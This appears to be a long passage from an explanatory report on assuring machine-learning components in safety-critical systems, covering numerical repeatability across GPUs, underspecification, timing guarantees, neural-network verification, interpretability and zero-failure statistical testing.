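Making the software batch-invariant slows it down. In a separate test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, the first batch-invariant version took 55 and an improved one took 42. The researchers had put little effort into optimising it, so it could probably be made faster.

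Batch-invariant kernels of this kind can still produce different results on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on four sets of test problems, using three types of GPU, and compared the text. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of the problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. The researchers then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on every GPU and avoid the specialised matrix units. With these kernels, only one problem across all the tests still produced different text. They traced the difference to the attention step, which their kernels do not cover.

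More precise arithmetic makes changed tokens rarer but cannot eliminate them. A token changes when the rounding difference is larger than the gap between the two leading candidates, and there are always a few near-ties. Cooper and colleagues found that making the arithmetic ten times more precise makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but that no level of precision stops them entirely.

In the same study, some apparent non-determinism came from changed inputs rather than arithmetic. One model's standard prompt included the current date, so the inputs changed when test runs continued past midnight. As a result, up to 37.6 percent of problems looked non-deterministic. Anyone investigating such differences should first check that the inputs are identical.

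### Integer arithmetic

Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the space available. Many embedded systems already convert their networks to 8-bit integers to save time and memory. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tested whether this conversion also makes the networks' results repeatable on Raspberry Pi computers with ARM processors, in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*.

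Switching between two kernel libraries on the same processor changed the numerical outputs of a small floating-point image classifier for all 1,000 test images, though it never changed the predicted label. The integer version's outputs were identical to the last bit with both libraries and on all four computers. Two larger networks also gave identical results on two processors, for 500 images each.

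The integer version, however, is a different model from the floating-point original. The two versions assigned different labels to 2.7 percent of images for the small network and to 8.0 and 6.8 percent for the larger ones. A team that ships the integer version therefore cannot rely on tests of the original.

Integer arithmetic does not guarantee repeatable results on every processor either. Some kernels for the x86 processors common in PCs and servers store the sum of two products in a space that holds at most 32,767. The processor stores a larger sum, such as 36,900, as 32,767. Kernels differ in how they pair the products, so they cap different sums and can produce different results from the same inputs.

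The label "int8" can also mean that only the stored weights are integers and the calculation still uses floating point. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested image generators with this kind of int8. One generator produced 100 images one at a time and then again in batches, from the same prompts, and no pair matched exactly. An exact rerun with the same batches reproduced every image.

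### Equal scores, different models

Controls on arithmetic make one trained model repeatable. They do not make a retrained model behave like its predecessor, even if the two get the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and code but different seeds. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, changing only the random choices in its final stage of training. They then tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on altered versions of them. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies:

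| Model | Ordinary | Brightness changed | Heavily pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 19.7 ± 2.4 |
| Larger model | 86.2 ± 0.1 | 72.3 ± 0.2 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |

The copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread in scores is more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies are about ten percentage points apart on pixelated photographs. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was not a useful predictor of how well it would do on pixelated ones.

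D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many models can fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and nothing in the process selects the ones that also cope with pixelation. One copy might rely more on outlines and another on texture, and both would work on sharp photographs. Even on sharp photographs, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 percent of the images on average, and for 51 percent of a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

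The pixelation figures need some caution, because nobody would rely on a classifier that is wrong four times out of five. The seed made little difference when brightness changed, which is a more likely problem on the road. The larger model also varied less. But the same effect appeared in a medical product, where ten versions of a model that detects eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital could face this situation if it buys a new camera.

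A stricter measure of robustness can vary even more. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. For 100 images per network, a verification program attempted to prove that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the answer. It did so for an average of 54 percent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. This was the widest spread among the several sizes of pixel change that Le and Cao report. The program had a five-minute limit per image, so a missing proof does not mean that the answer can change. With only ten networks, the exact spread is uncertain, but it is clearly far larger than the differences in accuracy.

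A team could train many copies of a network and keep the best. Le and Cao found that the networks that did well on half of the digit images also did well on the other half, but for photographs of frost on Mars the correlation between performance on the two halves was as low as 0.31. A team that selects a model this way should confirm its advantage on new data.

Recording the seed helps a team rebuild a model, but it may not be enough, because some training kernels add numbers in whichever order the cores finish. It is safer to store the trained parameters and attach the test results to that exact file.

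### Guaranteeing an answer in time

If SMIRK's detector sometimes needed a second to process an image, the car would sometimes brake too late. Engineers therefore look for the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long a program can take on a particular processor. Measurements alone do not establish it, since the slowest run in a test may not be the slowest possible. Engineers usually analyse the compiled program together with a description of the processor and add up the times along the slowest path.

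Neural networks suit this analysis in that most of them carry out the same operations whatever the image shows, although a detector may need extra time to merge overlapping boxes in a crowded scene. The processors are the difficulty. According to *MultiVic* (2025), GPUs and similar chips are fast but their timing is unpredictable, partly because their cores compete for shared memory. Processors with predictable timing exist, but *Work-in-Progress* (2024) reports that they are much slower than GPUs. Both papers propose new processor designs, which will not help a team that needs a certified processor now.

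Aircraft makers have to be even more conservative. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) write in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* that aviation is not yet ready for dedicated AI chips. Their tool converts a trained network into plain C code for ordinary processor cores. For a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, they calculated an upper limit of 29 billion processor cycles on one core, or 29 seconds per image at a billion cycles per second. Using four cores reduces the limit by only 8 percent, because the researchers did not divide the two large early layers that take up most of the time.

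Even this limit was calculated for a different processor, because the analysis software did not support the one on the researchers' test board. The researchers also did not analyse how the cores delay each other when they use memory at the same time, and instead added a safety margin. On the board, one layer took far longer than usual in one of ten runs. A guarantee has to cover such cases, and ten runs are too few to show how long the delays can be.

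Small networks are easier to manage. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, describe a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power. They require an answer within one millisecond and timed the network on two existing avionics processors. To make it faster, they replaced functions that need exponentials with upper and lower limits. This also keeps intermediate values within a known range, which prevents overflow.

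### What to fix and what to tolerate

The strictest way to control numerical differences is to demand identical outputs. Valot and colleagues do so for the weight estimator, whose outputs on the aircraft must match those of the trained model exactly. Test results from the training computer then remain valid on the aircraft, and any difference reveals a fault. But the team has to control the kernels, the compiler and the processor, which is realistic for a product with a single type of computer only as long as the manufacturer keeps making the chip. The team also stores the network's parameters separately from the program, so that it can retrain the model without changing the code. Retraining then invalidates the evidence about the model's behaviour but not the evidence about the code.

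The alternative to exact replication is a tolerance band. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on a version of the same estimator, calls exact replication a hard constraint and shows how to derive the permitted difference from the requirements. For example, if the average error may be at most 0.07 and the trained model achieves 0.053, the requirement is still met as long as no output on the aircraft differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017. The researchers repeated this calculation for eight measures of accuracy and adopted the strictest result, 0.008.

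On the avionics processor, the largest difference was 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than allowed. The team also tested how far it could simplify the arithmetic on an Intel server. The results stayed within the allowed band with 16-bit and 14-bit integers, but not with 12-bit or 10-bit integers.

This method is sound because the band comes from the requirements. Engineers often do the reverse and widen the band until a failing test passes, a habit that Thinking Machines criticises. However, the largest difference among 4,288 test inputs is not necessarily the largest possible, as the paper acknowledges. A band based on average error also works better for estimating weight than for deciding whether to brake, where a tiny difference near the threshold can reverse the decision. A team with a detector should check scores close to the threshold separately.

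For an embedded detector, it makes sense to freeze the parameters, build for one processor and use integer arithmetic if the accuracy allows it. The team should also record which kernels actually ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra once requested a particular kernel library, and the software used another without reporting an error. Customers of a hosted language model have fewer options, since the provider chooses the kernels and the hardware. They can send each test request many times and require every answer to be acceptable, which takes longer but matches how the system will behave in use.

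### Repeatable is not the same as predictable

An output is repeatable if the same input always produces it, and predictable if engineers know beforehand what it will be. Repeatability alone lets them predict outputs only if they can try every input in advance.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two neural-network systems that help aircraft avoid collisions. The networks run only on inputs from a fixed list, so engineers can check every answer before the aircraft flies. A look-up table covers the inputs the networks do not handle. In one of the two systems, the network handles 99.65 percent of inputs on average.

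Nobody can list every image a camera might produce. Even for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has 1,889 digits, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them. A detector with frozen parameters, exact arithmetic and guaranteed timing can still miss a person carrying a mattress if nobody has tested it on a similar image.

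## Verifying a model too complex to inspect

Engineers cannot test every input of a conventional program either, so they also read the code. If a braking routine compares a distance with a limit, a reviewer can see, without testing each distance, that it brakes at every distance below the limit.

SMIRK's pedestrian detector consists of a program that describes the layers and carries out the arithmetic, and a list of 7.5 million parameters. Code review will find ordinary mistakes in the program, such as swapped colour channels. Reading the parameters at one per second would take 87 days nonstop and reveal nothing about how the detector recognises pedestrians, because each number matters only in combination with many others. Large language models have billions of parameters. An operating system is also too big for one person to read, but a reviewer can judge it one part at a time because its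 programmers divided it into parts with separate jobs, which training does not do for a network.

Aircraft software engineers also trace each piece of code back to the requirement it implements, because code without a requirement may do something nobody asked for. They can't run this check on a network, because the parameters that make a detector respond to a runner on a bus advertisement may be the same ones it needs for real runners. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead expects a record of how each version of a model was produced, from the raw data through the training runs to the final file. The record helps investigators find the cause of a fault and confirms that the tested model is the one on the aircraft, but it doesn't explain what the parameters do.

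The parts around a model also make it harder to verify. According to the National Academies, a typical self-driving car has eight separate vision components feeding modules that combine their data and work out the car's position, and developers may train those modules too. Suppose a team retrains one detector and its confidence scores rise. A threshold chosen for the old scores now lets through more false detections, and a planning module trained on the old detector's mistakes now receives new ones. Improving one component can therefore make the whole car worse, so the team has to retest everything downstream.

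### What coverage measures miss

For the most critical aircraft software, testers must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a car brakes when an object is both close and confirmed as a pedestrian, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false.

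MC/DC is useful because untested branches can contain faults. A neural network has hardly any branches. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, and the program computes every neuron whatever the image shows. The most common function, called a ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Even if a programmer writes it as a branch, a single image will usually produce positive sums in some neurons and negative sums in others, so one test runs both sides of the branch and can reach 100 percent coverage.

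Researchers have tried to design a better measure. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Later versions divide the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into sections and count how many the tests reach. The DeepXplore software searched for inputs that both raised coverage and made several networks for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including steering decisions that would send a car into a guard rail, but the search for disagreements, rather than coverage, could explain much of that success.

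Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested coverage more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took existing methods for generating inputs that a network gets wrong and added a reward for higher neuron coverage. The resulting inputs exposed fewer faults, looked less natural and led the network to give mostly the same few answers.

High neuron coverage is poor evidence of safety. A branch in a program usually corresponds to a case that somebody had in mind, but a neuron need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and meaningless noise can activate many neurons. Very low coverage may still be a sign that a test set is too uniform, but an assessor learns more from counting how many scenarios in the operational design domain (ODD) the tests include.

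### A proof by hand

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof about a whole region of inputs. An engineer specifies the region and a property the output must have for every input in it. Software called a verifier then calculates upper and lower bounds for each layer in turn. If the bounds on the output are tight enough, they prove the property. If not, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again, until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

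For example, a warehouse robot might use a neural network with two hidden units to brake as it drifts from the centre of its lane. The input x is the drift in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. One hidden unit computes max(0, x), the other max(0, −x), and their sum is the output, which sets the braking force. The engineers want to prove that the output does not exceed 1.5 for any drift of up to one metre.

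When x is between −1 and 1, each hidden unit is between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either. An output of 2 would need both units to equal 1, and then x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The bounds are too loose because the calculation ignores the fact that both units depend on the same input. Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

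| Drift x | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, no split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The output stays below 1.5 in both cases, which together cover every permitted drift, so two short calculations prove this for infinitely many inputs. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.8, the proof would have failed, with a drift of 0.9 as a counterexample.

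Each ReLU can be in one of two states, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. A verifier can skip most cases, though, because fixing the states of some units often tightens the bounds enough to fix the others. Katz and colleagues found that trying both states of about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

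### The collision-avoidance networks

Their test case, ACAS Xu, became the standard one. The system advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers had worked out the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft computers. They tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft). It scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

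Engineers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties. One was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. They proved this for the network concerned in about five hours. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

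A third property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers then judged this behaviour acceptable. They may well be right, and a failed proof is a good way to discover a badly written requirement. But dropping a requirement after a network fails it is also convenient for the developer, so somebody independent should approve the decision.

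Proving all the properties would still not have shown that the aircraft avoid each other, because each property concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a series of turns and on how the aircraft respond. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole encounter. They started from every near-collision, meaning two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the networks' advice could have led there. To keep this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so they could run the networks on every grid point.

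They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that flies straight ahead. Even under these favorable assumptions, they found encounters in which the original, unrounded networks let the aircraft come too close. The rounded version was provably safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed. These were early prototype networks, so the result does not establish whether the collision-avoidance system itself is safe. It does show that an assessor who receives a list of proved properties should ask for the argument that connects them to the hazard.

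### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verifiers have improved enormously since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 of them performed on the same problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track on a computer with one graphics card. It bounds each unit with straight lines that depend on the input, instead of the fixed numbers in the robot example, so it keeps some of the information that the simple method throws away. These are some of its results:

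| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers for small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
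| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, and the winning verifier completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each. Formal verification is now practical for networks of this size with a handful of physically meaningful inputs. Aerospace companies have similar networks that could be verified. Collins Aerospace, for example, supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, together with properties to check, such as the range in which the prediction must fall for given sensor readings. Seven verifiers settled all 62 of those problems.

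Among the larger networks in the table, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled every problem on it. Some of those problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves little to bound. Transformers, the type of network behind most recent AI models, multiply intermediate results together, and those products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the transformer problems and left out images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample, so 123 out of 200 is not an estimate of how often verification works on transformers in general.

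In 2025 the National Academies judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, on the basis of the 2023 competition. On the whole that judgement still holds, although the VGG16 results make it look harsh on network size alone. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of their test pictures correctly, which is far too poor for any safety function. The problem closest to SMIRK used a cut-down object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box would still identify the object after any small change to the pixels. This is encouraging, but the resolution is very low for detecting a child at 100 metres.

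Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe some of the best classifiers of this kind. One classifies 84 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and a verifier can prove that its answer stays correct for 66 percent when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network with the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, gets 57 percent right, and the verifier can prove 35 percent for changes of that size. Ordinary networks get more than 95 percent of the same photographs right. This trade-off is a bad one for a pedestrian detector, which would miss far more people in exchange for guarantees about tiny disturbances.

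### Whether to trust the verifier

A proof can't be relied on if the software that produced it has a bug. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other verifier reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but it made ten errors on other problems, and the transformer set contains so few known counterexamples that it is unlikely to expose a faulty verifier. An assessor shouldn't accept such a result unless a second verifier produces the same one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

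Rounding also causes trouble. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a property proved with almost no margin may fail on the car's processor. The organisers had to specify one version of the software and a tolerance of 0.0001 to decide which counterexamples were valid. A developer can avoid most of this problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one required.

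Verifiers are becoming easier to obtain. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. A small company may therefore have less trouble getting a verifier than deciding what to prove with it.

### No formula for a pedestrian

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as ranges of distance and angle, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, for the same reason that nobody could specify the detector. Engineers therefore start with a hand-labelled photograph and prove that the detector's output stays the same for all images very close to it.

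Such a proof rules out some real problems, such as a detection that disappears because of slight camera noise. But it covers only images nearly identical to that photograph. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by large amounts and the proof no longer applies. The proof is also useful only if the original answer is right. If the detector misses a man in a dark suit, a verifier may be able to prove that it also misses him in every nearly identical image.

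Researchers have tried to define regions that are more relevant to driving. One set of competition problems covers camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another approach, which the National Academies consider promising, uses a second neural network to generate the variations. The verifier then treats the generator and the classifier as a single network, and the region is a range of generator settings. In the competition, six verifiers settled all 72 problems about handwritten digits that a generator had slanted. In a set closer to driving, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and another network estimates that distance from the picture. The winning verifier proved 8 of these 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12.

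This is the best available way to state a property like "at dusk", but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and somebody still has to show that its dusk images resemble real dusk. Verification is therefore most useful for small networks that process measurements and for the decision logic behind a perception system. For the camera network, verification adds a check on sensitivity to noise, but most of the evidence has to come from statistical tests.

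### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out why a model gives the answers it does. For image classifiers, they usually use a heat map that marks the image regions that most influenced the output. Other methods look for the training examples that influenced a decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects detailed technical explanations for developers and certifiers and simpler ones for pilots and other users. Where developers cannot explain a model fully, the agency expects additional safety measures.

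The argument for these methods is that they can expose faults. A heat map of the classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow would highlight the background, and a developer could then collect pictures of bears on grass. An ordinary test might never reveal the problem, because the bears in the test pictures also stand in snow. The National Academies consider explanations important for finding such shortcuts and also suggest changing the background of test images to see whether the classifier's answer changes. The two methods work well together, because developers can use altered images to test a cause suggested by a heat map.

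Sceptics reply that a plausible picture is easy to mistake for an explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, then redrew the heat maps. Some popular methods produced almost identical maps, which therefore could not have depended on what the network had learned, though other methods passed the test. Even an accurate map shows only where the network found its evidence. If the bright region is a pedestrian's coat, the detector may have learned to recognise people or merely coats. The National Academies add that using explanations is labour-intensive, like debugging, because a person has to study them one at a time.

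A more ambitious approach tries to work out the model's calculation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, does this for one of the company's language models. It identifies internal features that correspond to recognisable concepts and traces how they combine to produce an answer. One example shows the model planning a rhyme before writing the line. The paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. This is a serious weakness for an assessor, because the dangerous behaviour may lie in the unexplained three quarters.

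Google DeepMind published a more discouraging result in March 2025. Its researchers tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. Features extracted with sparse autoencoders, then a leading method for finding readable concepts, did worse than a simple classifier trained directly on the same activity. The team deprioritized work on the method. The simple classifier is a useful product of looking inside a model, but it is another ML component that needs its own safety evidence.

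Interpretability is thus much better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. A heat map that highlights the snow is reason enough to send a classifier back to its developers, but even a hundred sensible heat maps do not justify approving it. Developers should turn each suspicion into a test that anyone can repeat, such as showing the model the same pedestrian with and without a coat, and put the result in the safety case with the heat map as background.

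## Showing an acceptable failure rate by testing

In a statistical test, engineers run a system under realistic conditions and count its dangerous failures, without looking inside it. A system fit for a safety function should hardly ever fail, so the best result is a long run with no failures. Engineers can use simple arithmetic to work out how much such a run proves.

### The zero-failure formula

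Suppose a system has a constant probability p of failing dangerously in each hour, independently of the other hours. The probability that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is (1 − p)ᵀ, which is very close to e^(−pT) when p is small.

After T hours without a failure, the testers want to claim that the true rate is below p. They would be wrong if the rate were p or higher and the system had been lucky. A system with a rate of exactly p is this lucky with probability e^(−pT), and a worse system is lucky less often. Testers who accept a 5 percent risk of passing such a system have 95 percent confidence in their claim. For any confidence C, they need e^(−pT) = 1 − C, so the required time is:

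T = −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no more than p per hour, the system must run without a failure for −ln(0.05)/p hours, or about 3/p. At 99 percent confidence, it must run for about 4.6/p hours. The formula also works for miles or demands, if p is a rate per mile or per demand.

| Claimed limit | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
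|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The 30 million hours that Exida suggests for a proven record are enough to claim a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, if no dangerous failure occurs in that time. A single failure raises the hours needed to claim a rate p from 3/p to 4.7/p.

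Modest targets require few test cases. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop checkouts. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the software lets through fewer than 5 percent of under-age customers, testers need to try it on about 60 under-age faces, and it must make no mistakes. For 0.5 percent they need about 600 faces, and for 0.2 percent about 1,500.

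The proposed test sets the age threshold after the software has estimated the ages, just above its highest estimate for an under-age face, so the software cannot fail. The researchers acknowledge that this can make the result too optimistic. SMIRK's developers did better by setting their detector's threshold before the final test.

### The same limit in ordinary software

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If the computer failed at exactly that rate, testing ten copies at once would take 114,000 years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

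They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

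The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that needs to respond only once a month. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A flight computer and SMIRK's camera system each process ten or more inputs a second, so they have little idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different argument. If someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini still defended the extreme target. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance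 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier argument and found that it still held, but they objected to two uses of it. Some readers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford. Others argued that since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to approve software for the way it was developed. Littlewood and Strigini replied that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, the people deciding whether to accept the risk should be told so.

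Showing a given failure rate takes no more testing for an ML component than for ordinary software. But makers of ordinary software can add evidence from code reviews and traceable requirements. Much of that evidence is missing for a neural network, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests.

### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known application to machine learning is *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, which compares self-driving cars with human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to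 cover that distance.

This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Four million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

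Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that self-driving cars are safe by test driving alone before selling them. This conclusion depends on the size of the test fleet, and fleet sizes have since changed a great deal.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers knew before the test, which the zero-failure formula leaves out. An assessor first states how probable different failure rates seem, then raises or lowers those probabilities based on the test results. But with few or no failures, the resulting estimate depends heavily on details of the starting probabilities that nobody can justify.

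Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one belief, for example 90 percent confidence that the car meets its design goal. The method then searches all the detailed beliefs compatible with it for the one that gives the least favourable result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to the RAND example, with a design goal of a car 100 times safer than a human driver.

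When no deaths occur, the least favourable belief is that the car either just meets the goal or is very slightly worse than a human driver. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and 69 million miles are enough. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

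The same formula gives the mileage for other starting beliefs:

| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Miles without a death to show it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The bottom row shows that the reduction in test miles comes from the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who is already 95 percent sure that the failure rate is acceptable needs no test miles, while one who gives even odds needs almost as many as Kalra and Paddock calculated. The method is sound, but the assessor must justify the starting belief with evidence other than the road test.

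Zhao and colleagues suggest that such evidence could come from a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means and which can stop the car safely. The backup would be a good reason for confidence if it could prevent most fatal crashes, but it would need its own way of detecting danger. The researchers say that the problem of justifying a strong enough belief remains unsolved.

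The method also requires much more testing after a fatal accident. With 90 percent starting confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable belief is that a car that meets its goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it. A company that adopts the method to reduce test miles should agree in advance to accept this increase too.

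### Assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Suppose a car causes one crash per 10 million miles at dusk and none at other times. If 1 percent of the test miles are at dusk, the measured rate will be about one crash per billion miles. Customers who drive 10 percent of their miles at dusk will crash at ten times that rate.

The age-estimation test has the same weakness. It uses equal numbers of faces for each age from 12 to 17, but software mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult much more often than it does a 12-year-old. In a shop where most under-age customers are 17, the software will make mistakes more often than in the test. Testers therefore need to know how often each condition occurs in use, and to sample accordingly.

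The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but successive video frames usually are not. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines the case where an assessor is unsure whether the trials are independent. In the extreme case, the outcome of the first test determines all the others. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand then has a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million.

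If an assessor allows even a 5 percent chance that successes cluster, conservative confidence in the system first rises as tests pass without a failure, then peaks and falls towards zero. The longer the perfect run lasts, the more plausible it becomes that the tests are too easy or that the marking software is missing failures.

The fall in confidence comes partly from the method, which assigns all the doubt to the most damaging form of dependence. Few assessors would lose confidence in a system because it kept passing tests. But the warning is useful, and testers can respond by varying the tests and by planting failures to see whether the marking software catches them.

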